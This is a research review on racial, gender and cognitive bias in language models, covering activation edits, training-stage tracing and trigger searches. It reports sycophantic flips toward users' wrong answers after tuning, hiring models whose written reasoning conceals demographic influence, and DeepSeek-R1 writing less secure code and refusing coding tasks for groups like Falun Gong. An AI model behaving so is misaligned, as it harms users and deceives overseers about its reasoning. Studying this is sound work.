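Removing information about race from a model tests whether its ordinary decisions depend on that information, and does so more directly than steering. Suppose a model selects Black applicants for interviews more often than equally qualified White applicants. If a researcher makes the model's representation of race the same for every applicant and the gap closes, the gap probably depended on that representation. This conclusion holds only if the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same, because a model that rejects everyone also shows no gap. Researchers therefore need to check acceptance rates and, ideally, compare the result with the effect of removing an unrelated part of the activations.

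### Deleting a direction or moving it to the midpoint

Let r_W and r_B be the mean activations at one layer for applications with White and Black names, and let u be the direction of the difference between them, scaled to length 1. The projection v · u measures how far an activation v lies along that direction. Deleting the direction sets the projection to zero:

v_new = v − (v · u) u.

Affine concept editing sets it to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections:

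v_new = v − (v · u − b) u, with b = (r_W · u + r_B · u) / 2.

Suppose r_W is (5, 6) and r_B is (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The average projections onto u are 7.8 and 2.8, and b is 5.3. The table shows the results of both methods on two versions of one application.

| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (6, 5) | (3, 1) |
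| Original projection | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| After deleting the direction | (1.44, −1.08) | (1.44, −1.08) |
| After moving it to the midpoint | (4.62, 3.16) | (4.62, 3.16) |

Both methods make the two versions identical in this example, although real pairs also differ in other directions. Deletion moves the activations by 7.6 and 2.6 units, to a projection of zero, which neither group normally comes near. The midpoint edit moves them by 2.3 and 2.7 units and leaves them between the two groups, where later layers are more likely to work normally. It also avoids the very large multipliers that made the mortgage steering results hard to interpret.

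### Hiring gaps that appear with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first measured a gap in model behaviour. They gave models 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. When the prompt contained little besides the résumé, the average race gap was below 2 points in all four open-weight models.

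The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Average gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates. When the prompts included details about Meta, the race gap was 8.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 for GPT-4o.

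Part of the increase could come from greater selectivity. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of candidates under the simple prompts and 40% with Meta's details. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, that change alone would raise its race gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5, far below the measured 11.6.

Diversity language on Meta's careers page doesn't explain the gaps either, because they stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted it. Wording can still matter in other settings, since *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that inclusive job advertisements gave non-White candidates an advantage in some models.

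Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning reduced the gaps. Karvonen and Marks write that it eliminated them, but their appendix still reports an average race gap of nearly 4 points for GPT-4o. Adding the top-10% rule brought the gaps back to about 5 to 8 points.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's demographic details. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her skills from military work were transferable, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search on the same dataset and found similar race and gender biases. But Grok 4.1 Fast often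 discussed demographic factors openly in its reasoning.

Later studies also find that instructions do little to reduce bias, but they differ on which groups the models favour. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women with Japanese résumés even when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* found that instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. In a Singapore study, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues removed names from 100 résumés and added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

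### Closing the gap with a midpoint edit

Karvonen and Marks derived race and gender directions from an existing set of short synthetic scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions. They used activations from all tokens to calculate one direction per attribute at each layer, then applied the midpoint edit at every layer and token while the model processed the real résumés. In early tests, deleting the directions instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

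They also divided each coordinate of the mean difference by its standard deviation before scaling the direction to length 1. This reduced the damage to Gemma 3's general ability, but the edit no longer removes the whole mean difference. If the two coordinates in the earlier example had standard deviations of 1 and 4, u would become about (0.95, 0.32), and the group means would still be 2.8 apart after the edit, down from 5.

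The table shows race gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black candidates. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | Meta's details, edited | College clue | College clue, edited | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
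| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The college test added an alumni network to anonymized résumés. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. These colleges may also signal prestige or other qualities. But the race direction came from a separate dataset without these college cues, and removing it still closed most of the gap. This is the study's best evidence that the models inferred race from the college and that this affected their decisions.

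Karvonen and Marks's claim that the edit always kept bias below 2.5 points is true only of averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Gemma 3 12B's average gender gap was only 0.7 points, but the model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. The gap for each instruction is based on about 220 decisions per group, so some of the variation is probably noise.

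The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted for interviews overall. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B accepted about 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit and 67% of both after it. Mistral went from 34% and 46% to about 33% for both, closing the gap almost entirely by accepting fewer Black candidates. So moving activations to the midpoint between two groups doesn't necessarily produce an acceptance rate between the groups' original rates. Under the simple prompts, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, which suggests that the edit does little harm when there is no gap to close. Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with edits along random directions, which would help show how much of the effect is specific to race and gender.

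The researchers could run the interview experiments on closed models too, but could test the edit only on open-weight ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a similar representation underlies the gap in GPT-4o or Claude.

In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks also examined models that seemed fair on simple prompts. Those whose answers depended more on race-related or gender-related SAE features tended to show larger gaps between groups when the prompts included realistic details. Latent bias may therefore predict unfair decisions, but they tested few models and warn that they could have selected this pattern by chance.

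### Searching for a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They wrote synthetic profiles for university admission and hiring, using names that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted White applicants 26% more often than Black ones, and Llama hired Asian applicants 60% more often than White ones.

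Their bias score measures how much a model's decisions on the same profile vary across four names. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection), averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections. Gemma's score of 13.5 in admissions means the name changed the decision for 27% to 31% of profiles.

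Instructions often increased bias. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring bias score from 8.6 to 20.3. A sentence rejecting affirmative action reduced the score to zero, but only because the model then turned down every applicant.

To find a representation of race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search. A subspace is a set of directions within the activation, and this method learns one by trial:

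1. Take a target application and a source application with a different name and different qualifications.
2. Record the model's answer to the target's qualifications with the source's name.
3. Run the target application, but replace the part of its activation that lies in the candidate subspace with the same part from the source.
4. Adjust the subspace until the answer in step 3 matches the one in step 2 as often as possible.

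If P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, step 3 is

h_new = h_target − P h_target + P h_source.

In the earlier example, u spans a one-dimensional subspace. Replacing the White-named version's projection onto u, 7.6, with the Black-named version's, 2.6, moves (6, 5) to (3, 1).

On new pairs, the swaps gave the right answer up to 85% of the time for Gemma and about 72% for Llama, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best results came from the last token of the prompt. The subspaces were large (500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072), so they probably captured information about more than race.

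The researchers then tried two ways of removing the information. Race averaging replaces the subspace's contents with their average across applicants, and race projection deletes the subspace.

| Model and task | Original bias score | After race averaging | After race projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0.0, rejects everyone |
| Llama, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
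| Llama, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | 0.0, rejects everyone |

Averaging reduced Gemma's scores by 57% and 38% and changed overall acceptance only slightly. In Llama's hiring decisions, averaging replaced one large gap with another, as acceptance fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a possible explanation for this reversal. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. Suppose changing the name moves the answer by 2 logits, and the learned subspace alone moves it by 6. The remaining dimensions must then move it by about −4. Averaging the subspace removes the 6 and leaves the −4, which is a gap in the opposite direction.

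Distributed alignment search tends to find subspaces with exaggerated effects when its training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, as the standard one does. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a learned direction moved a model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Changing the objective to aim for the natural effect removed most of the excess in their experiments. They didn't test Nguyen and Tan's subspaces, which could have the same problem. An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), describes one possible cause, in which the learned direction activates a normally dormant part of the network.

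### Why one edit transferred and the other mostly did not

Nguyen and Tan also learned a race subspace in one setting and used it in another. The table gives Gemma's bias scores. The last two columns show comparison edits that don't target race.

| Subspace learned from → used on | Original | Race averaging | Change in acceptance, points | Random subspace deleted | Whole layer averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
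| Admissions → hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 | 4.0 | 20.7 |
| Free text → bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| Bulleted list → free text | 10.9 | 6.4 | +2 | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| Name only → race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 | 23.0 | 5.1 |

In the transfer from free text to a list, the edited model accepted fewer than 4% of applicants, so the bias score alone is misleading. The apparent success of the transfer from admissions to hiring is modest, because deleting a random subspace worked nearly as well. None of Llama's subspaces transferred usefully.

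Karvonen and Marks's directions, by contrast, transferred from short synthetic scenarios to long real résumés, probably because the two studies found their representations differently. Karvonen and Marks used a mean difference, which describes how activations vary with race across many scenarios and tokens. Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which finds whatever changes the answer to a particular kind of prompt, and applied the result at one layer, on the last token. The model is about to answer at that point, so the activation also reflects its evaluation of the applicant and the format of the question.

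The amount of information removed matters too. Karvonen and Marks changed two directions per layer in models of 12 to 27 billion parameters, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions in much smaller models, which often then accepted or rejected everyone. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains their contrasting results. Running both methods on the same open-weight model and prompts would help separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

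### Side effects and decisions where the attribute matters

Removing an attribute is harder when it is associated with the quality a model should judge. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear methods such as *LEACE* (2023), which makes the smallest change that gives two groups the same mean activation. In one of the paper's tests, the task is to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube.

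Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one. After erasure, any linear score has the same average in both groups. If the score also revealed nothing about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, it would average some value a for those with a collapsed lung and b for everyone else. Equal group averages then require

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.2a + 0.8b,

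which is true only if a = b. The score would then be useless for diagnosis. Erasure must therefore either lose the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues found this remaining information in all four image models they tested on pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs.

An eraser fitted to real applicants' files could remove relevant information along with race, because race may be associated with college or work history. The hiring experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose names independently of qualifications. Using scenarios that differ only in demographic details to learn which direction to remove, as Karvonen and Marks did, reduces the risk.

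Removing race information worked less well on clinical notes than on résumés. Ahsan and Wallace deleted race-related SAE features from Gemma 2 models. When the 2B model wrote fictional cases of cocaine abuse, deleting the features reduced the share featuring Black patients from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But when the models assessed real notes or decisions about pain treatment, deleting the features changed the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by less than 3%. Prompting worked better here, as an instruction to ignore race reduced the racial difference in four of five tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical concepts in realistic cases.

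An edit can also affect groups it doesn't target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen others. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with White candidates, and men with women. Disability would be worth adding, since *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* found that models selected disabled candidates 6% less often.

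Treating groups identically is sometimes a mistake, such as when a model advises men and women on cancer screening. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested whether models recognize legitimate differences between groups, and found that some models abandoned correct answers when instructed to be unbiased. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that such failures may come from a model applying a simple fairness rule instead of answering the harder question, rather than from an inability to recognize the differences. Neither result comes from editing activations, but removing sex information from every layer could plausibly cause the same errors. An employer can limit the edit to résumé screening, but a general-purpose chatbot would need a way to switch it off for medical questions.

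## Tracing biases to stages of training

Editing a model's activations can show what its decisions depend on, but not how training produced that dependence. To find out, researchers compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, one checkpoint with the next, or models whose training differed only in the random seed or the data. They also search the training text for patterns that match a bias. The first comparison requires only the weights of both models. The other methods require checkpoints, training data or the computing power to train a model again.

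*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should aim to predict a model's behaviour from early signs in training, then intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that produces the behaviour they want. Most research on bias is still observational.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether cognitive biases come from pretraining (the stage that produces the base model), from the instruction data or from chance. It uses cross-tuning, which trains each of two base models on its own instruction data and on the other's. Models that share a base should have similar biases if the biases come from pretraining, as should models that share instruction data if the biases come from those data.

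The researchers chose OLMo 7B and T5 11B because both have public training data and recipes, and because tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One of these biases was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50.

OLMo's instruction data were Tulu 2, a set of conversations. T5's were Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, from which the researchers drew 350,000 examples. They trained all four combinations of model and dataset using LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. They trained each combination with three random seeds, making 12 models. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights. They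 then measured 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' collection, using treatment-and-control scores. The table shows four of the biases, averaged over the seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
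| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Framing and belief bias depend on the base model, while loss aversion and negativity bias (giving bad news too much weight) depend more on the instruction data. To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a vector and measured how well different groupings separated the vectors. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a model's average distance is a to the others in its group and b to those in the other group, then

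s = (b − a) / larger of a and b.

With a = 1.2 and b = 1.3, s is 0.08. The average over all models can range from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the groups overlap heavily. The researchers also ran k-means, an algorithm that forms groups from the scores alone, and repeated the analysis with a separate score for each scenario.

| Models grouped by | 12 models, one score per bias | 12 models, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral models, one score per scenario |
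|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model works better than grouping them by instruction data in every column. Both base models were trained on both sets of instruction data, so shared instruction data can't explain why models with the same base resemble each other. K-means clustering of the scenario scores also separated the models by base, with two exceptions.

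However, models with the same base were only somewhat closer to each other (1.18 apart on average) than models with different bases (1.33). The seed averages in the paper's appendix imply that changing the instruction data moves OLMo's vector by 0.93 and T5's by 0.74, while changing the base model moves the vector by 0.98 for models tuned on Tulu 2 and by 0.91 for those tuned on Flan. The base model matters somewhat more, but these distances don't justify the paper's conclusion that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

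The seed alone can also reverse a bias. OLMo's status quo bias after training on Tulu 2 was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds, and T5's in-group bias after training on Flan was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. A researcher who tuned each model only once could mistake such a difference for an effect of the data. Averaging over seeds helps to some extent, as the averages correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original, fully tuned models.

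### What two pairs of models cannot show

The 12 models came from only two base models. More seeds give a more precise estimate for each base model, but they don't show how base models differ in general. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the study can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from the effects of other differences that existed before tuning. LoRA might also understate the effect of instruction data, because it changes less of the model than full tuning.

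The check on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B avoids the last problem by using six fully tuned models that other groups had released. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split by base model would arise by chance one time in ten. One source also released all three Mistral models and none of the Llama 2 models, so the Mistral models could group together partly because of how that source tuned them.

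### Social bias from one checkpoint to the next

Van der Wal (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Taking a Step Back*, followed gender bias in a small language model from the start of its training. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. At each checkpoint, van der Wal trained a classifier to tell male words from female ones, such as "son" and "daughter", using the model's word vectors. Early in training, information about gender was spread across each vector. After about four passes through the text, a single number in the vector was enough to identify gender with around 90% accuracy.

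That number mainly marked female words, while information about male words remained spread out. So deleting one gender direction from the final model's stored vectors reduced the female bias of occupation words but increased the average male bias. Three rounds of deletion reduced bias in a sentence-comparison test with little damage to the model, and deletion worked better at the end of training than after the first training pass. Gender was less concentrated in the two transformers that van der Wal examined, BERT and Pythia 70M, where the classifier needed up to 10% of the numbers in each vector.

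In larger models, social bias also appears early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured it at hundreds of checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia with the benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both contain pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50% means no overall preference. In OLMo 2 1B, the scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then changed little, even during instruction tuning.

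Early emergence is partly unavoidable. A model that hasn't yet learned what "lazy" means can't prefer it for its meaning, so the score must start near 50%. The more informative result links the scores to the training text through pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x and y) / (p(x) × p(y))].

Suppose "nurse" appears in one passage in 1,000, "she" in one in 10, and both in one in 5,000. If the words occurred independently, they would appear together in one passage in 10,000. They appear together twice as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of association, is log 2, or about 0.69. Yahia and colleagues calculated how much more strongly the group was associated with the stereotyped wording than with the alternative. From step 2,000 onwards, the models tended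 to show stronger stereotyped preferences where this difference was larger, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation fits the idea that models absorb stereotypes as they learn which words go together, but does not prove it.

### Retraining with other seeds or other text

Changing the training and running it again is a stronger test. In 2023, Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues replaced male pronouns with female ones in Pythia's training text. Van der Wal recounts that they then compared the CrowS-Pairs scores of the original and altered models at four sizes. This was an early example of researchers using published training data to test a suspected cause directly. Such experiments remain rare because they are expensive.

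Tracing a bias to a stage of training requires an estimate of how much models differ by chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provided one in *PolyPythias* by training five small Pythia models with nine new seeds each. The models learned grammatical gender between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, and began to strongly favour male words at about the same time. Bias scores varied considerably between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias.

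Yahia and colleagues' analysis of the 410-million-parameter versions supports this suspicion. Across ten seeds, overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, but scores for physical appearance ranged over 19.44 points, equivalent to 14 of the category's 72 sentence pairs. Training error spiked in two of the ten runs, so unstable training may account for some of the spread.

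Yahia and colleagues then compared 25 models of about one billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of text. Some selections left out one source from a collection called Dolma. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. Mixing Dolma with another collection, DCLM, had no consistent effect either. The StereoSet score was 60.97% with Dolma alone, 61.92% with DCLM alone and 63.49% with a mixture containing 75% DCLM.

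The study compared only one run per selection, and many of these differences are no larger than chance could produce. If the random seed matters as much here as in the smaller Pythia models, the difference between two runs on identical text would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. The study also reports that removing any source from Dolma increased bias about physical appearance, but every comparison uses the same baseline model. If that model's bias score happened to be low, every removal would appear to increase bias.

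Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their results suggest that later training leaves the bias scores they measured largely unchanged. But none of their changes to the pretraining text reliably reduced bias, so the study doesn't show that intervening during pretraining works better.

### Searching the training text

Searching the training data takes much less compute than retraining a model. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) took up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male words. The researchers then collected more than three million texts about the same occupations from the base OLMo 7B model and two tuned versions. The base model followed the proportions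 in Dolma closely but mentioned women even less often. The final tuned version over-represented women in most occupations.

The tuning data explain this reversal only in part. In the instruction data, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, which is more balanced than Dolma but still a majority. The next stage trained the model to prefer some answers over others, and the preferred answers had a smaller male skew than the rejected ones (12.8% against 20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this contrast pushed the model towards mentioning women. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require retraining the model on balanced pairs of answers.

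Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3 7B. They prompted the base model and three successive tuned versions for stories about people in 15 occupations, without stating their gender. The first tuned version had instruction tuning, the second added training on preferred answers, and the third added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table converts the paper's odds ratios into probabilities for an occupation where the base model writes female characters half the time.

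| Version | Odds of a female character, relative to base | 95% confidence interval | Probability, if 50% in base |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the last two stages added anything. The increase from the base model is clear, but part of it may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the tuned versions followed an instruction. Thaler and colleagues also had to prompt their base and tuned models differently.

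In OLMo 3's instruction data, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure explains the shift. Word counts may be too crude, since they can't show, for instance, whether women are especially common in the few examples that ask for a story about an invented person. Researchers with the data could search for those examples, remove them and retrain the model.

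Occupational stereotypes also persisted despite the general shift towards female characters. Across all versions, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists.

### Biases that tuning adds

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against pretraining as the main source of bias. The study gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer or an earlier turn in which the assistant appears to have chosen one. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the suggested wrong answer with it.

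| Model family | Flips by base model | Flips by tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

In four families, the tuned model flipped at least 25 times as often as the base model. But the base models' low counts don't necessarily mean that they resisted the cues. Llama's tuned version flipped on about 5,950 questions, so the test contained at least that many. With four options, a model that guessed at random both times would flip on one question in 16, or at least 370 questions. Llama's base version flipped on only 11, so its answers must have been very stable. It may have kept its correct answers, or it may have kept choosing the same letter. Its accuracy without the cue would help distinguish the two. The prompts were also written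 as conversations, which suits tuned models better.

Gupta and colleagues therefore tested whether a base model's activations could predict which questions its tuned version would flip on. They scored the predictions from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For an explicit suggestion, the average score across the four families other than Qwen was 0.70 with the cue in the prompt and 0.54 without it, so the base models already carried some trace of this bias. For five other kinds of cue, the average was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without. The tuned models' own activations scored 0.83 and 0.73. This comparison favours the tuned models, since the flips being predicted are their own, but it supports the view that tuning strengthened these biases considerably.

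### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

Cross-tuning measures which models resemble each other, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured how much bias a model has before and after tuning. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Suppose base model A scores 0 and 0.2 on two biases, base model B scores 0.2 and 0, and tuning adds 0.3 to every score. A then scores 0.3 and 0.5, and B scores 0.5 and 0.3. A cluster analysis would group the tuned models by base model, because all the differences between them come from pretraining, even though tuning produced three-quarters of each model's total bias.

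The OLMo 3 experiments fit this account well. Tuning made female characters more common across occupations, but the differences between occupations persisted. Itzhak and colleagues also found that base models scored close to zero on the biases they compared before and after tuning, so "planted in pretraining" describes a disposition that appears only once a model is tuned. Their cross-tuning covered instruction data but not training on preferred answers, which is a plausible source of the tendency to agree with users.

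The measured effect of tuning also depends on the type of output. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences in base and tuned versions of three small models. Tuning increased the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and reduced it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. They then disrupted the part of a sentence that named the group and used activation patching to restore the model's preference. Activations from the base model worked about as well in the tuned model as its own did, and vice versa, so tuning seems to have left the underlying associations in place. But sentence probabilities are a poor guide to how a tuned model replies to a question. In *Aligned but Blind*, tuning reduced a model's open agreement with stereotypes and increased its stereotyped word pairings, so a single measure could suggest either that tuning hides bias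 or that it adds it.

The evidence best supports the view that many of the associations and some of the differences between models come from pretraining, while tuning can change how strongly a bias appears, in which direction and in what kind of answer. Running the misleading-cue test on cross-tuned models would show whether the size of the bias it measures depends more on the base model or on the tuning data.

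### Weights without training data

Researchers who have only a base model's weights can tune the model on public instruction data, as in cross-tuning. But they can't tell when a bias appeared during pretraining, or repeat pretraining with a suspected cause removed.

Qwen2.5's base model was the only one of the five that often followed misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers report using earlier instruction-tuned models to help filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. The base model may therefore have learned this habit in pretraining from text shaped by the earlier models' instruction tuning. Outsiders can't test this by removing the synthetic text and retraining, because they don't have the data.

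Few models allow the full range of comparisons because few are fully open. Itzhak and colleagues list the difficulty of finding suitable models as a limitation of their study. Research on how bias develops in modern language models therefore relies heavily on OLMo and Pythia. The largest model that Yahia and colleagues followed through training has 13 billion parameters, less than 0.5% as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

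## Failures that appear only under certain prompts

Researchers can trace a bias to a stage of training only if they know which bias to look for. Some researchers instead search for faults that nobody has identified yet, such as a model writing worse code when the prompt mentions a certain topic. Random prompts would rarely contain the detail that triggers such a fault, so the researchers list details that might matter and test each one.

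Open weights help because a researcher can run the model without the filters and hidden instructions that a hosted service may add. The researcher gives the model the same tasks many times, varying a detail that should make no difference, and measures the quality of the results. Running the same prompts through other models shows whether the effect is specific to one model.

### Political trigger words and insecure code

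The best-known search of this kind is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The plain version described R1 only as an assistant that generates code. Others added a client, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each task five times under each of 121 versions, for 250 replies per version and 30,250 in total.

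Another language model scored each reply from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the replies, and the model's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

The table combines CrowdStrike's figures with earlier ones from its own tests, which Tom's Hardware reported in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

| Client in the prompt | Replies with vulnerable code |
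|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system for the Islamic State | 42.1% |

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for these cases. In one example, when asked for payment software in PHP for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote code that contained hard-coded passwords or keys and wasn't valid PHP.

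R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the model without external filters, these refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. R1 may have learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" while DeepSeek was training it to follow Chinese rules on political content, and these associations may have affected its code. Tom's Hardware mentions another possibility, that the training data contain less good code from places such as Tibet. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.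 Running the same prompts through R1's base model would help show whether the effect came from later training.

CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it has a commercial interest in public concern about insecure code. That is a reason to look for independent evidence rather than to dismiss the result.

### The cost of testing many triggers

With 120 versions to compare against the plain prompt at the usual 5% threshold, about six differences would look significant by chance even if no trigger had any effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to about 0.04%.

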